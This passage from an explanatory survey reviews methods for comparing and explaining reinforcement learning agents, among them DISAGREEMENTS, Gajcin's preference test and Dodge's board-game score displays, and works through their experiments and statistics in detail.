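DISAGREEMENTS depends on several conditions that both experiments met. Some agents and environments do not meet them, and later methods remove only some of these conditions.

#### Random choices

The algorithm makes each agent take its highest-valued action every time. This doesn't affect an agent that already does so, but it misrepresents one that acts randomly on purpose. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move a third of the time. If it always took the move with the highest Q-value, it might play rock in every round, and the summary would show a much worse player than the real one.

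If the agents chose randomly, they could disagree even when their policies were identical. For example, two copies of an agent that goes left half the time and right half the time would disagree in half of their decisions. A version of the method for random agents would have to compare the probabilities in π(s) and set a threshold for how large a difference counts as a disagreement.

#### A simulator that can go back

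After every disagreement, the algorithm has to restore the simulation exactly as it was, which is easy in Frogger but impossible on a real road. The rest of the environment also has to behave similarly on both paths. If the other cars move randomly and a lorry pulls out in front of only one agent, the difference in outcomes comes partly from luck.

#### Q-values and their errors

Some agents have no Q-values to rank with, and other agents' Q-values may be wrong. If both agents overestimate the value of a dangerous lane, their total will be high and the algorithm will treat the lane as a good place to end up. Adding the values also gives a weak agent as much influence as a strong one.

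The rewards an agent actually collects can be used instead of such estimates. Lee, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, treats a state as important if switching to a baseline policy there would greatly change the agent's total reward. The method explains the change by comparing how often the agent visits different states before and after the switch. This avoids adding two agents' estimates together, but it needs a reward that is meaningful for both policies. ClearLane and FastRight have different rewards, so someone would have to decide which one to count.

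#### Continuous actions

Frogger has four actions, so it is obvious when two agents choose differently. Two robots that can turn by any angle almost never choose exactly the same one, so nearly every state counts as a disagreement. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) points out that a threshold for how much the actions must differ would help, but that someone would have to tune it for each application and it could greatly affect the summary.

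Du and colleagues measure the size of the difference instead. At each step, they subtract one robot's action from the other's, number by number, square the results and add them up. If one robot moves by (1, 0) and the other by (0, 1), the difference is 1² + 1² = 2. This isn't enough on its own, because two robots that swerve repeatedly in opposite directions would score highly and still end up in almost the same place. So when either robot reaches its goal, they also add the same kind of difference between the robots' final states, multiplied by a constant.

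Their method also searches for situations where the difference between the agents is large, whereas DISAGREEMENTS uses whatever situations come up in its games. In their example, two robots each have to cross their own copy of a room, through a crowd of ten simulated people. The copies run at the same time with the same events, so a lucky gap in the crowd cannot open for only one robot. A search algorithm controls the events and tries many sequences, concentrating on those that have made the robots differ most. The method needs no Q-values, but it needs a simulator that it can reset to the start.

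Du and colleagues tested the method on 40 people with three versions of one robot, saved at different points in its training. The robots' average rewards were 10, 16.5 and 21.5. The comparison was with videos of randomly generated situations:

| Task | Random situations | Searched situations | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two robots | 54% | 95% | 50% |
| Put three robots in order | 30% | 65% | 17% |

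About 80 per cent of people agreed that it was easy to tell their middle-ranked robot from their top-ranked one after watching situations found by the search, compared with 35 per cent after watching random ones. The search made no noticeable difference to how easy people found it to tell their bottom-ranked robot from their middle-ranked one.

These are large improvements over random situations. But Du and colleagues did not compare their method with DISAGREEMENTS, so the experiment does not show which works better. Unlike last-state importance, their measure reflects only how far apart two robots are, not whether either is in a better position. Two robots going round a crowd on opposite sides can therefore score highly even if both routes are equally good. And because the search looks for extreme situations, it may find ones that the robots would rarely meet. A buyer who saw only those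 situations could correctly identify the better robot and still overestimate how often the difference would matter.

#### More than two agents

DISAGREEMENTS compares two agents at a time, and Amitai and Amir list a version for more agents as future work. Du and colleagues handle three robots by searching each pair separately. Six agents make fifteen pairs, so with two videos per pair and five clips per video, someone using DISAGREEMENTS would have to watch 150 clips and combine fifteen separate judgements into one ranking. Du and colleagues found that ranking three robots was much harder than choosing between two, and they suggest running all the agents in one search.

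No later work seems to have extended the summaries in this way. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists only two works under policy comparison, DISAGREEMENTS and *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). The latter collects disagreements by the same procedure to study the preferences behind them. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) also uses contrasting clips, but to compare an agent with its updated version.

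Someone who measured the distance between whole policies would not have to watch all fifteen pairs and could decide which to watch first, although the distance alone would not show which agent was better. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes each agent's policy in logical rules and measures how far apart the rules are. The choice of measure matters here too. For two warehouse robots that learned to work together, comparing how the rules were written made the robots look less alike than they were, while comparing what the rules meant showed them becoming more alike during training.

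## Telling different preferences from different ability

Two driving agents each have to move into a lane where another car is driving. One speeds up and pulls in ahead of the car, and the other slows down and pulls in behind. The agent that slows down may put more weight on safety, or it may never have learned to overtake. A list of disagreements doesn't show which explanation is right, and the buyer needs to know because only caution could be a good reason to choose that agent.

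In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Jasmina Gajcin and her colleagues proposed a way to tell differences in preference from differences in ability. They call a difference ability-based if one agent is generally better at the task, and preference-based if both are competent but follow different strategies. An agent's preferences come from its reward, which may give more weight to speed or to safety. The researchers criticise earlier comparison methods, including DISAGREEMENTS, for treating every difference as one of ability.

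Counting disagreements doesn't distinguish different preferences from different ability either. In one comparison, an agent disagreed with a cautious agent 1,490 times in 1,000 games, but it disagreed 2,910 times with another agent that had the same reward and the same amount of training as it did.

### The test for a preference

The method finds the disagreement states of two agents, A and B, much as DISAGREEMENTS does, except that A leads in every game. For each disagreement state, it also stores the paths the two agents take over the next k steps (disagreement trajectories) and the states where those paths end (disagreement outcomes).

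A disagreement counts as preference-based only if it meets three conditions:

1. Both agents are confident in their choice: [max softmax Q_A(s) + max softmax Q_B(s)] / 2 > α
2. They value the disagreement state s about equally: |V_A(s) − V_B(s)| < β
3. Each values its own outcome about as much as the other values its own: |V_A(o_A) − V_B(o_B)| < γ

Softmax turns an agent's Q-values into shares that add up to 1. The share of action a is e^Q(s, a) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions, so an action well ahead of the others gets a share close to 1. V is the agent's highest Q-value in a state, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Gajcin and colleagues suggest at least 0.8 for α and at most 0.1 for β and γ.

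If two agents see the same potential in a situation and achieve it equally well, but are sure about different actions, they probably have different preferences. If one is much less satisfied with its outcome than the other, it probably drove worse.

This test can keep disagreements that DISAGREEMENTS leaves out, such as the earlier one between FastRight and SocialDistance, whose opposite preferences cancelled out. The test picks out this disagreement because each agent valued its own last state at 0.9, so the gap between the outcomes is 0.

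### One disagreement from start to finish

The experiments use a simulated three-lane road. The agent starts in the middle lane and has to merge into the right lane, where another car drives straight ahead at a constant speed. At each step, the agent can speed up or slow down by 10 per cent, turn the steering wheel 3 degrees either way, or do nothing. It receives 1,000 points for merging and loses 1,000 for crashing. Its reward also depends on smaller factors, such as its progress along the road and its distance from the other car.

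Suppose two competent agents, Careful and Fast, are level with the other car and have these invented Q-values:

| Action | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 610 | 650 |
| Slow down | 620 | 630 |
| Steer left | 590 | 620 |
| Steer right | 580 | 610 |
| Do nothing | 616 | 647 |

Careful slows down and Fast speeds up, so they disagree. Softmax gives Careful's choice a share of 0.98 and Fast's 0.95, for an average of 0.97, which is above 0.8. After rescaling, suppose Careful values the state at 0.70 and Fast values it at 0.74. Ten steps later, Careful is behind the other car and values its position at 0.85, while Fast is ahead of it and values its position at 0.88. The agents' values differ by 0.04 at the start and 0.03 after ten steps, so the disagreement counts as preference-based. If Fast had ended up half off the road, with a value of 0.40, the gap between the outcomes would have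 been 0.45 and the method would have discarded the disagreement.

The method then compares the outcomes of all the disagreements it has kept. Each state is a list of numbers that includes the agent's position across the road (x), position along the road (y), heading (h), speed (v) and steering wheel angle (u). Suppose there are three disagreements, and Careful's final speeds are 12, 13 and 12 while Fast's are 18, 19 and 17. The differences are 6, 6 and 5. A paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference could easily be due to chance, gives a p-value of about 0.003, below the cut-off of 0.05, so speed goes into the explanation. The method does the same for the other features, then fills in a template to produce a sentence such as "Careful prefers states with v smaller compared to Fast".

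Gajcin and colleagues obtained a longer explanation when they compared a safety-oriented agent with a more aggressive one. In it, the safety-oriented agent prefers states with smaller x, y, h and v and larger u. The agents' rewards differed only in the weight on progress, yet the explanation lists five features. Two of them, y and v, both reflect slower driving. The distance to the other car is a likely reason for merging behind it, but it can't appear in the explanation because it is not one of the features that describe a state. A buyer would therefore have trouble telling the agent's goals from their side effects. The template also leaves out the size of each difference.

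### Testing the method without people

Gajcin and colleagues trained a safety-oriented agent whose reward gave no weight to progress. They then raised that weight to 1, 2, 3 and 4, leaving the others unchanged. At each weight, they trained an agent and its twin for 100,000 steps and a third agent for 10,000. A successful method would find preference-based disagreements between agents with different strategies, but none between twins or between a competent agent and an undertrained one.

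These are the numbers of disagreements over 1,000 games, with k set to 10:

| Weight on progress | With the safe agent | Preference-based | With the twin | With the undertrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 | 2,910 | 2,691 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 | 2,000 | 2,001 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 | 1,843 | 2,006 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

None of the disagreements with twins or undertrained agents counted as preference-based. The same was true for the agent with a weight of 1, which also looks right given how it drove. It was the only one of the four that merged behind the other car, as the safe agent did, and its average speed was below its starting speed. The others merged in front.

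The method passed all three checks, but they were fairly easy. The undertrained agents had learned no meaningful strategy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can recognise an agent that drives slightly worse than another. It also includes no pair in which one agent is both less able and differently motivated. The table also shows totals of exactly 2,000 or 3,000 disagreements in 1,000 games, which suggests that many of the games were nearly identical, with the same two or three disagreements each time. If so, the zeros come from far fewer distinct situations than the totals suggest.

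The evaluation involved no people, so it can't show whether the explanation would help anyone choose a car. Studies of other contrastive explanations are not especially encouraging. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) found that, by at least one measure, people generally preferred a complete description of a policy when it was no longer than the contrastive one. When the contrastive description was much shorter, there was no significant difference. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 people chose between pairs of example explanations and preferred those that covered an agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. A comparison of overall strategies does cover strategy, but a list of five letters gives little information.

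In *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin (2025) later asked people to compare agents with different preferences, but used another kind of explanation. Each explanation showed a situation similar to the current one in which the agent would have acted differently.

### When poor driving looks like a preference

Suppose a third agent, Reckless, has the same reward as Careful. By luck, it had plenty of room whenever it overtook during training, so it learned that overtaking is safe. When it is level with the other car, it is confident that it should speed up and values the state at 0.72. Ten steps later, it has squeezed in front and values its new state at 0.86. Compared with Careful's 0.70 and 0.85, these values meet all three conditions, so the explanation would be that Reckless prefers higher speeds.

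But suppose Reckless crashes in one merge out of five. Counting only merges and crashes, it averages 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 1,000 = 600 points, while a Careful agent that never crashes averages 1,000. Reckless's overtaking is then a mistake by its own reward. The method misses this because it checks whether each agent is satisfied with its outcome, and a poor agent can be satisfied when it shouldn't be. Counting crashes over many games would reveal the problem.

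The method can also make the opposite mistake and discard disagreements that come from different preferences. Agents with different preferences should often value the same state differently. If Careful values a slow traffic jam at 0.8 and Fast values it at 0.3, the gap is 0.5, and the method discards any disagreement there. The discarded cases may include some where the difference in preferences matters most to a passenger.

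The confidence condition depends on the units of the reward. If Q-values ran from 0 to 1, the largest possible softmax share among five actions would be e / (e + 4), or about 0.40, so no disagreement could reach the threshold of 0.8. Dividing all of Careful's rewards by 100 would not change which way of driving is best, but it would reduce the share of its chosen action in the example from 0.98 to 0.23. Because the condition averages the two agents' confidence, a disagreement can also pass when one agent is quite unsure. For example, shares of 1 and 0.65 average 0.825.

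The choice of k can also change the result. Five steps after the disagreement, Fast might still be alongside the other car and value its position at 0.60, while Careful has already dropped back and values its own at 0.80. The method would reject the disagreement with k set to 5 but accept it as a preference with k set to 10.

The explanation also depends on how the designer described the state. Speed and position are easy to put into a sentence, but an agent that drives from camera images might have only the brightness of thousands of pixels. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the three thresholds and compares only two agents. They hoped to learn the thresholds automatically, but that would not correct an agent's mistaken estimates.

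A more basic difficulty is that behaviour alone can't reveal what an agent prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how a machine might infer a person's goals from her behaviour. They treat a policy as the result of a planner turning a reward into actions, and prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. A car that always merges in front might have a reward for speed and a good planner, or a reward for staying behind and a planner that does the opposite of what the reward favours. It might also have no goal and follow a fixed rule, and its driving would be the same on every road in all three cases.

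Choosing the simplest account doesn't solve the problem, because some of the absurd accounts are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that can't be drawn from the behaviour. Gajcin's method uses the agents' Q-values as well as their behaviour, but it still assumes that those values are roughly right. Her thesis also assumes that the two policies have the same abilities. Someone would therefore have to check that both agents are competent before using the method, and Reckless would ideally fail that check.

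### Comparing results on each objective

Another approach is to measure how well each agent does on each objective separately. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. In the road test, the first car was ten minutes slower and the second made ten hard stops, so neither dominates the other. But both would dominate a car that was ten minutes slower and also made ten hard stops, and the buyer could reject that car whatever her priorities were.

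When only two agents are compared, however, a weak one can look like a reasonable compromise. The second car doesn't dominate a car that loses an hour but never brakes hard, because the second car brakes harder. The first car does dominate it, because it brakes just as gently and loses only ten minutes. Adding another agent to the comparison can therefore show that an apparent preference is a lack of ability.

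In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) apply similar reasoning to a single agent's behaviour. They record how the agent acts, sort the recordings into types of behaviour, and train new policies with one type left out each time. For a simulated running robot, one type might be long leaps, which increase speed but use more energy. If a new policy does worse on every objective, they suspect poor training data. If it does better on one objective and worse on another, they take the missing behaviour to be part of a trade-off.

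An agent can also explain its choice by its results on each objective, which is more useful than listing state features. Gajcin describes a method by Sukkerd and colleagues (2020) in which the agent names an objective it could improve by following another policy, states how much this would worsen a different objective, and says that the improvement isn't worth it. A buyer can disagree with that judgement because she knows what she would gain and lose.

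But scores on the objectives can hide differences too. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, give the example of a submarine that must balance the value of the treasure it collects against the time it takes. Two policies with similar scores on both objectives may send it in opposite directions, and one direction may lead into another country's waters. To find such cases, Mone and colleagues record 50 trajectories of each policy, use a neural network to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, and average each policy's lists. They then flag pairs of policies that behave very differently despite having similar scores, and an analyst has to decide whether the difference matters.

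This approach doesn't need Q-values. In *Navigating Trade-offs* (2024), Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues grouped policies by their scores and behaviour together, but used Q-values to identify the important moments. Mone and colleagues criticise that method for being very sensitive to its design choices and for working only where Q-values are available.

Some differences between agents reflect neither ability nor preference. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* examines a game in which two agents cooperate against an adversary. The two partners trained for the same task, but their policies differed from each other nearly as much as from the adversary's. This is probably because they had divided the work, for example by each covering a different landmark. Someone who mistook this for a difference in ability and replaced one partner with a copy of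 the other might leave a landmark uncovered.

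## An interactive tool for inspecting board-game agents

Dodge and colleagues built a tool that lets the user choose most of what she sees. In the methods described so far, an algorithm or a researcher made that choice. The user picks two agents, steps through a game between them, and looks up how one of them rated any square at any of its turns. The researchers used the tool to study how well people could rank six agents. Five of these were "mutants", copies of a trained agent with random noise added to their networks.

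### A small game with familiar rules

The agents play an MNK game, a general form of tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns placing pieces on an M by N board, and the first to get K in a row wins. Tic-tac-toe is 3-3-3. Dodge and colleagues chose 9-4-4, which has nine columns and four rows (36 squares) and requires four in a row to win.

Dodge (2022), in *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI*, compares this game with StarCraft, a strategy game the same research group had used before. A game of StarCraft takes 15 minutes to an hour. Players also move a camera around the map, so participants in earlier studies saw different actions during the same stretch of play. An MNK game lasts at most 36 moves, and the whole board is always in view.

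Most people know tic-tac-toe, so the rules of 9-4-4 are easy to teach, but few people know 9-4-4 well. Their inexperience is useful to an experimenter because an expert might predict a good agent's move from knowledge of the game, without understanding the agent. The experimenter can also make the game easier or harder by changing M, N or K.

The simplicity has drawbacks. Other methods, such as search, can play this game well without a neural network, and Dodge cites a 2019 proof that the first player can always win on this board. A display with a score for every possible action is practical for 36 squares but would be useless for millions of options.

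### From the board to a move

Dodge's dissertation includes a log of a real decision by one of the mutants, which was playing X on this board:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | · | · | · | X | · | O | O | O | · |
| **2** | · | · | · | · | X | · | X | · | · |
| **3** | · | · | X | O | X | · | X | X | · |
| **4** | · | · | · | O | · | · | O | O | O |

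X can win at once by playing F3. If it plays anywhere else, O can win on the next move at E1, I1 or F4, and X can't block all three. The agent chooses its move as follows:

1. The program turns the board into two grids, one marking the agent's own pieces and the other marking its opponent's.
2. A convolutional neural network, which is a type of network that looks for local patterns in a grid, estimates the chances of a win, a loss and a draw for each of the 36 squares.
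3. The program subtracts the chance of a loss from the chance of a win. This gives each square a score between −1 and 1.
4. It changes the score of every occupied square to −1.
5. It turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a square at random, so that the choice nearly always falls on one of the best.

These are the network's estimates for three of the squares:

| Square | Win | Loss | Score |
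|---|---|---|---|
| F3, which wins | 0.618 | 0.377 | 0.618 − 0.377 = 0.241 |
| D2, the next best legal square | 0.434 | 0.563 | 0.434 − 0.563 = −0.129 |
| E1, which blocks one of O's threats | 0.237 | 0.757 | 0.237 − 0.757 = −0.520 |

The network estimated the chance of a draw as zero everywhere. Before step 4, D1 had the second-highest score on the board, even though X already had a piece there. The network had evidently not learned to avoid occupied squares, so the program had to rule them out.

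Step 5 uses Gumbel-softmax, a variant of softmax that adds random noise, with each score divided by a "temperature" of 0.1. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores. With ordinary softmax at this temperature, F3 would be e^(0.370 / 0.1), or about 40, times as likely as D2. The log shows a probability of 1 for F3 and 0 for every other square, and X played F3 and won.

Without some randomness, the same two agents would play the same game every time. With too much, they would pick weak squares too often, because weak squares greatly outnumber strong ones. Dodge points out that if 35 poor squares each had a 2 per cent chance of being chosen, one excellent square would have only a 30 per cent chance.

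The agent correctly chose F3, but its estimates were poor. The network gave F3 a 62 per cent chance of winning, although the move was certain to win. It also gave D2 a 43 per cent chance, even though that move would have lost at once to a competent opponent. The correct scores were 1 for F3 and −1 for every other square.

Dodge traces the agents' weak defence to their training, though the noise in this mutant's network may be partly responsible. To work out what the network should predict, the program tried each empty square, played ten games from there with both sides moving at random, and counted the results. A random opponent often misses a winning move, so an agent that learns from such games will underestimate threats. For example, after X plays D2, three of the 20 empty squares win for O, so a random O would win on its next move only 15 per cent of the time.

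Ten games is also a small sample. If a square leads to a win in half of all random games, it will lead to three or fewer wins in ten games about 17 per cent of the time. The training penalised an error on an occupied square as heavily as the same error on a winning square, although only the error on the winning square is likely to lose a game.

Even so, after 125,000 training games the original agent beat a randomly moving opponent 98.2 per cent of the time. Dodge and colleagues needed an agent whose estimates were accurate enough to make sensible explanations, even if it didn't play perfectly.

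Unlike the Q-values in earlier methods, the score needs no rescaling, because win and loss chances mean the same thing for every agent. But it doesn't distinguish a guaranteed draw from a square with an even chance of winning or losing, since both score 0.

### Three displays of the same scores

The tool shows the board at the top and one of three displays underneath. Each display plots the agent's scores on the vertical axis, including its scores for occupied squares. Dodge and colleagues kept the board and the display separate so the designs would also suit other games, although they acknowledge an overlay might be easier to use.

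**Scores Through-Time** has time on the horizontal axis. Each time the agent moves, a new column of 36 small rectangles appears, one for each square on the board. The rectangle for the square it chose is in the agent's colour. Hovering over a square on the board highlights its rectangle in every column, and hovering over a rectangle highlights the matching square. The user can see how the agent scored all its options at each turn and whether it chose one of the highest-scoring options. The display's main drawback is that rectangles with similar scores overlap.

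**Scores On-the-Board** splits the same information into 36 small charts, arranged like the squares of the board. Each chart shows how good the agent rated one square, with a new point for every turn. Hovering over a square highlights its chart, and vice versa. The points don't overlap, but with 36 charts, the user may not know where to start.

**Scores Best-to-Worst** sorts the squares at each turn from the highest score on the left to the lowest on the right, with no time axis. The latest turn is in the agent's colour, and earlier turns are in grey, which gets lighter with age. Hovering over a square on the board highlights its score at every turn, but hovering over a score works only for the latest turn. This display is best for comparing the agent's options. A steep drop at the left means one square scored well above the rest, while a flat line means many were nearly tied.

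### One missed block in each display

Suppose O has pieces on C2, D2 and E2, and X has one on B2. O can complete this row only at F2, so X should block there unless it can win immediately. Instead, X plays G4, which it scores at 0.35. It scores F2 at 0.11, after scoring it at 0.10 and 0.12 on the two previous turns.

In Scores Through-Time, the coloured rectangle for G4 is at the top of the latest column, which makes the decision look sensible. The user has to hover over F2 to find its rectangle among the others. This also highlights F2 in the two previous columns, at about the same height, so she can see that the agent's estimate for F2 hardly changed as O built its row.

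In Scores On-the-Board, the chart for F2 is right beside the three squares that O occupies, and its last three points are almost level. This makes it easier to connect the low score with the threat. One participant in the ranking study wrote that this display revealed "consistent mis-scoring of obvious defensive moves". But the user can't easily tell how many squares the agent preferred to F2, because she would have to compare F2's chart with 35 others.

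Scores Best-to-Worst makes that easy to see. If F2 is the fourteenth rectangle from the left, the agent preferred thirteen other squares. F2's position also helps to explain the mistake. If F2 had scored almost as high as G4, the agent might have recognised the need to block and picked G4 by chance, but it was never likely to play a square it ranked fourteenth.

With all three displays, the user has to notice the threat herself before she knows which square to check. The displays also do not show why the score was low. The network might have failed to detect O's row, or it might have detected it but learned from random games that O would probably not complete it.

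### The work of comparing agents

The tool shows the scores of the agent playing X but not those of its opponent. To compare two agents, the user has to switch from one to the other and remember the first one's scores. The two agents will usually be in different positions as well. If one agent's best square scores 0.6 and the other's scores 0.2, the first agent may be in a stronger position, or it may be overconfident.

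One participant in the ranking study tried to make the comparison fairer by starting a game for each agent against the same opponent and advancing all the games two decisions at a time. This required switching between agents 357 times, while no other participant switched more than 17 times. The agents were therefore at the same stage of the game, but their boards could still differ because each agent had chosen its own moves.

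A map of the differences between two agents' scores could have spared the user much of this work. Each network scores all 36 squares in a single pass, so a program could give both agents the same board and subtract one set of scores from the other. If a second agent scored the block on F2 at 0.80, the map would show a difference of 0.69 there. As with any explicit encoding, the user would still need the original scores next to it.

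### Predicting an agent's next move

Later studies used the same displays to test how well people understood a single agent. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, recruited 86 people who did not study computer science and randomly assigned them to eight groups. Each group saw a different combination of the three displays, from none to all three. Everyone watched the same agent play three games and then predicted four of its moves in a fourth.

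Only 10 of the 86 people predicted the first move correctly. Three were right about the second, three about the third, and 80 about the fourth, which won the game. A random guess among the empty squares has about a 3 per cent chance of being right, so about three people would have got each move right by chance.

When answers were scored as right or wrong, people did no better than chance on the second and third moves, although they were not guessing. On the second move, 53 people chose the same square, G3, which the agent ranked among its top four. They got no more credit than if they had chosen the square it ranked last.

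The agent's random choices also make this kind of scoring unfair. On the first prediction, its best two squares scored 0.2118 and 0.2009. With ordinary softmax at a temperature of 0.1, the agent would be only about 12 per cent more likely to choose the better square than the other. Even someone who knew the agent's scores exactly could easily have predicted the wrong square.

#### Giving partial credit

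Koujalgi and colleagues propose several ways to measure how wrong a prediction is:

- **Loss in value** is the agent's score for the square it chose minus its score for the predicted square.
- **Loss in rank** is the number of places between those two squares when the agent's scores are in order.
- **Letter grades** put the ranks into groups. The agent's top four squares earn an A, the next four a B, and so on down to an F for anything below sixteenth place.
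- **Modified rank-biased overlap** combines a group's predictions into one ranking by counting votes, then compares it with the agent's ranking. The result runs from 0 to 1, and agreement near the top counts most.

The first two measures, loss in rank and loss in value, can differ greatly for the same mistake. Someone who predicted the agent's second choice would lose one place in rank on either of the first two moves, but she would lose 0.0109 in value on the first move and 0.0427 on the second, where the agent's preference was clearer.

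The overlap measure needed modifying because, on the fourth move, the standard version gave 0.57 to a group in which everyone was right and 0.65 to a group in which some people were wrong. The modified version gives them 1 and 0.955.

These are the average losses for each group, where lower is better:

| Displays | Rank, first move | Rank, all moves | Value, all moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 4.4 | 0.056 |
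| Through-Time | 5.1 | 4.6 | 0.071 |
| On-the-Board | 7.2 | 4.2 | 0.053 |
| Best-to-Worst | 7.1 | 3.9 | 0.077 |
| Through-Time and On-the-Board | 9.6 | 4.3 | 0.054 |
| Through-Time and Best-to-Worst | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.065 |
| On-the-Board and Best-to-Worst | 15.4 | 5.9 | 0.067 |
| All three | 6.8 | 4.1 | 0.070 |

The only significant difference was on the first move, where people with On-the-Board and Best-to-Worst did worse than the others in rank (p = 0.042). When Koujalgi and colleagues left out this group, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.68).

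This is weak evidence that the two displays confuse people when they appear together. Each group had only about eleven people, and those who saw either display alone did better on this move than those who saw neither. If the displays had no effect, four independent tests at the 5 per cent level would still produce at least one significant result about 19 per cent of the time.

Which group did best also depends on the measure. People who saw only Best-to-Worst had the lowest loss in rank over all four moves but the highest loss in value. The difference comes mostly from the fourth move, where anyone who missed the win lost a great deal of value. A researcher who uses partial credit therefore has to decide which mistakes matter most. The displays did not clearly help here on any measure, since the group without them did about as well as the others.

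Koujalgi and colleagues acknowledge that they found only one significant difference with partial credit, and none without it. Although partial credit distinguishes a near miss from a bad guess, it can't separate people who all choose the same square. They also used it to reanalyse an earlier experiment, in which 124 people predicted 14 decisions by an agent with four possible actions, and found no significant differences between the groups.

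### Redesigning the displays for different users

People who use a tool may also differ in how they solve problems. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) tested a redesign intended to suit a wider range of users. Of the 69 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, 34 used a web version of the original displays and 35 used the redesign.

The development team had made its changes with GenderMag, a method for finding features of software that suit some ways of solving problems better than others. It covers why people use technology, how they process information, how confident they are with computers, how they approach risk and how they learn.

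The team worked through the tool from the point of view of Abi, an imaginary user. Abi avoids risks, has little confidence with computers and uses technology mainly to get a task done. She likes to gather plenty of information before acting and to learn step by step. These traits are statistically more common among women. At each step, the team asked whether Abi would know what to do and whether she could tell that her action had worked.

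This led to 13 changes, including written instructions, clearer labels and a summary of each display. Participants mentioned two changes most often. Hovering over a score now showed the exact chances of a win, a loss and a draw, so users could tell a likely draw from an even chance of winning or losing. The tool also listed the top five squares from the agent's previous move, with their scores.

#### Better descriptions of the agent

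Participants watched three games, predicted 17 moves, and wrote about the agent's behaviour and mistakes. The researchers awarded points for each correct idea and deducted points for certain wrong ones. For example, a participant gained 15 points each time she wrote that the agent ignored its opponent's moves, and lost 5 each time she called it random or illogical.

People with the redesigned displays scored 129 on average, versus 109 for the others. Their odds of mentioning the agent's neglect of its opponent were 4.6 times as high, and their odds of calling the agent random were about a quarter as high. The redesign may therefore have helped people recognise why the agent missed blocks.

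The overall improvement is less certain than it looks. Hamid and colleagues got a p-value of 0.049 from a one-tailed test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-tailed test would give about 0.098, which is not significant. They justified the one-tailed test on the grounds that earlier studies of GenderMag had all found benefits, but a redesign can also do harm. People could also raise their scores by repeating the same correct idea.

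The 27 people who mentioned the exact percentages or the top-five list scored 144 on average, while the eight who mentioned neither scored 80. This does not show that the two features caused the difference, because people who wrote longer answers had more chances both to mention a feature and to earn points.

Participants who mostly shared Abi's traits averaged 141 with the redesign and 113 with the original. Women averaged 127.5 with the redesign and 99 with the original. Hamid and colleagues found both differences significant, again with one-tailed tests. Men's scores also rose, but not significantly. The gap between the median scores of men and women fell from 44 points to 24, which the researchers describe as a 45 per cent improvement in equity. That percentage is only a rough estimate, because the 28 men and 36 women were split between two versions of the tool.

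#### Slightly worse predictions

The redesign did not improve people's predictions. Hamid and colleagues measured errors by loss in value, ignoring whether the difference was positive or negative. The average error was 0.126 with the redesign and 0.113 with the original, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.089).

The top-five list probably contributed to this. It showed the agent's top squares from its previous turn, before the opponent had replied. If the reply changed little, those squares were often still good predictions. But on move 9 of the first game, the agent played F3, which was not on the list. F3 was predicted by 20 of 34 people with the original displays but only 8 of 35 with the redesign, and another 10 of those 35 chose a square from the list.

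In this kind of test, any display of the agent's scores has to be out of date, because the current scores would reveal the answer. People therefore have to work out how the opponent's last move changes the scores. A short list of good squares may have encouraged some of them to skip that step.

Hamid and colleagues argue that being able to predict an agent matters only for some purposes. Someone buying a self-driving car may need to know whether it will brake for a pedestrian, but not which route it will take. They asked their participants to understand and describe the agent, so they consider the prediction score less relevant to their study. They accept that the score would matter more if people had to decide whether to let the agent play for them, as participants did in the Pac-Man studies.

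## Ranking six board-game agents from best to worst

In their 2022 study, Dodge and colleagues asked ten people to use the tool to rank six agents from best to worst. The researchers needed agents that clearly differed in quality, in an order they could measure. Training six agents separately would have taken more computing time, and some might have turned out equally good. So they trained one agent and made damaged copies of it.

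### Making worse copies of one agent

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers each layer multiplies its inputs by. To make a mutant agent, the researchers copied the trained network, picked one layer and added a random number to every weight in it. The random numbers came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0, so they raised weights about as often as they lowered them. The standard deviation controlled the size of the changes. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a weight of 0.5 would usually end up between 0.4 and 0.6, while with 1 it would usually end up between −0.5 and 1.5 and could easily become negative.

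The researchers tried standard deviations of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on each of six layers, which produced 24 mutants. They chose five of these to join the original agent.

The method borrows from mutation testing, which computer scientists first described in 1978 as a way to check a program's tests. An engineer deliberately puts a small error into the program, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and runs the tests on this "mutant". If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. If every test passes, the tests would probably also miss a similar accidental error. Some mutants are hard to kill. Changing > to ≥, for example, matters only when the two values are equal.

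For agents, a person with an explanation takes the place of the tests. If she can't tell a damaged agent from the original, the explanation hasn't helped her see the damage. A little noise makes the two hard to tell apart because the damaged agent still plays almost like the original, while a lot of noise makes it play almost at random.

Mutation works on nearly any neural network and needs no further training. Dodge and colleagues estimate that their whole project took several days on two or three ordinary desktop computers. They could have damaged the network more selectively, for instance by changing only the neurons that respond to a certain feature, but someone would have to work out a new way to do this for each game and network.

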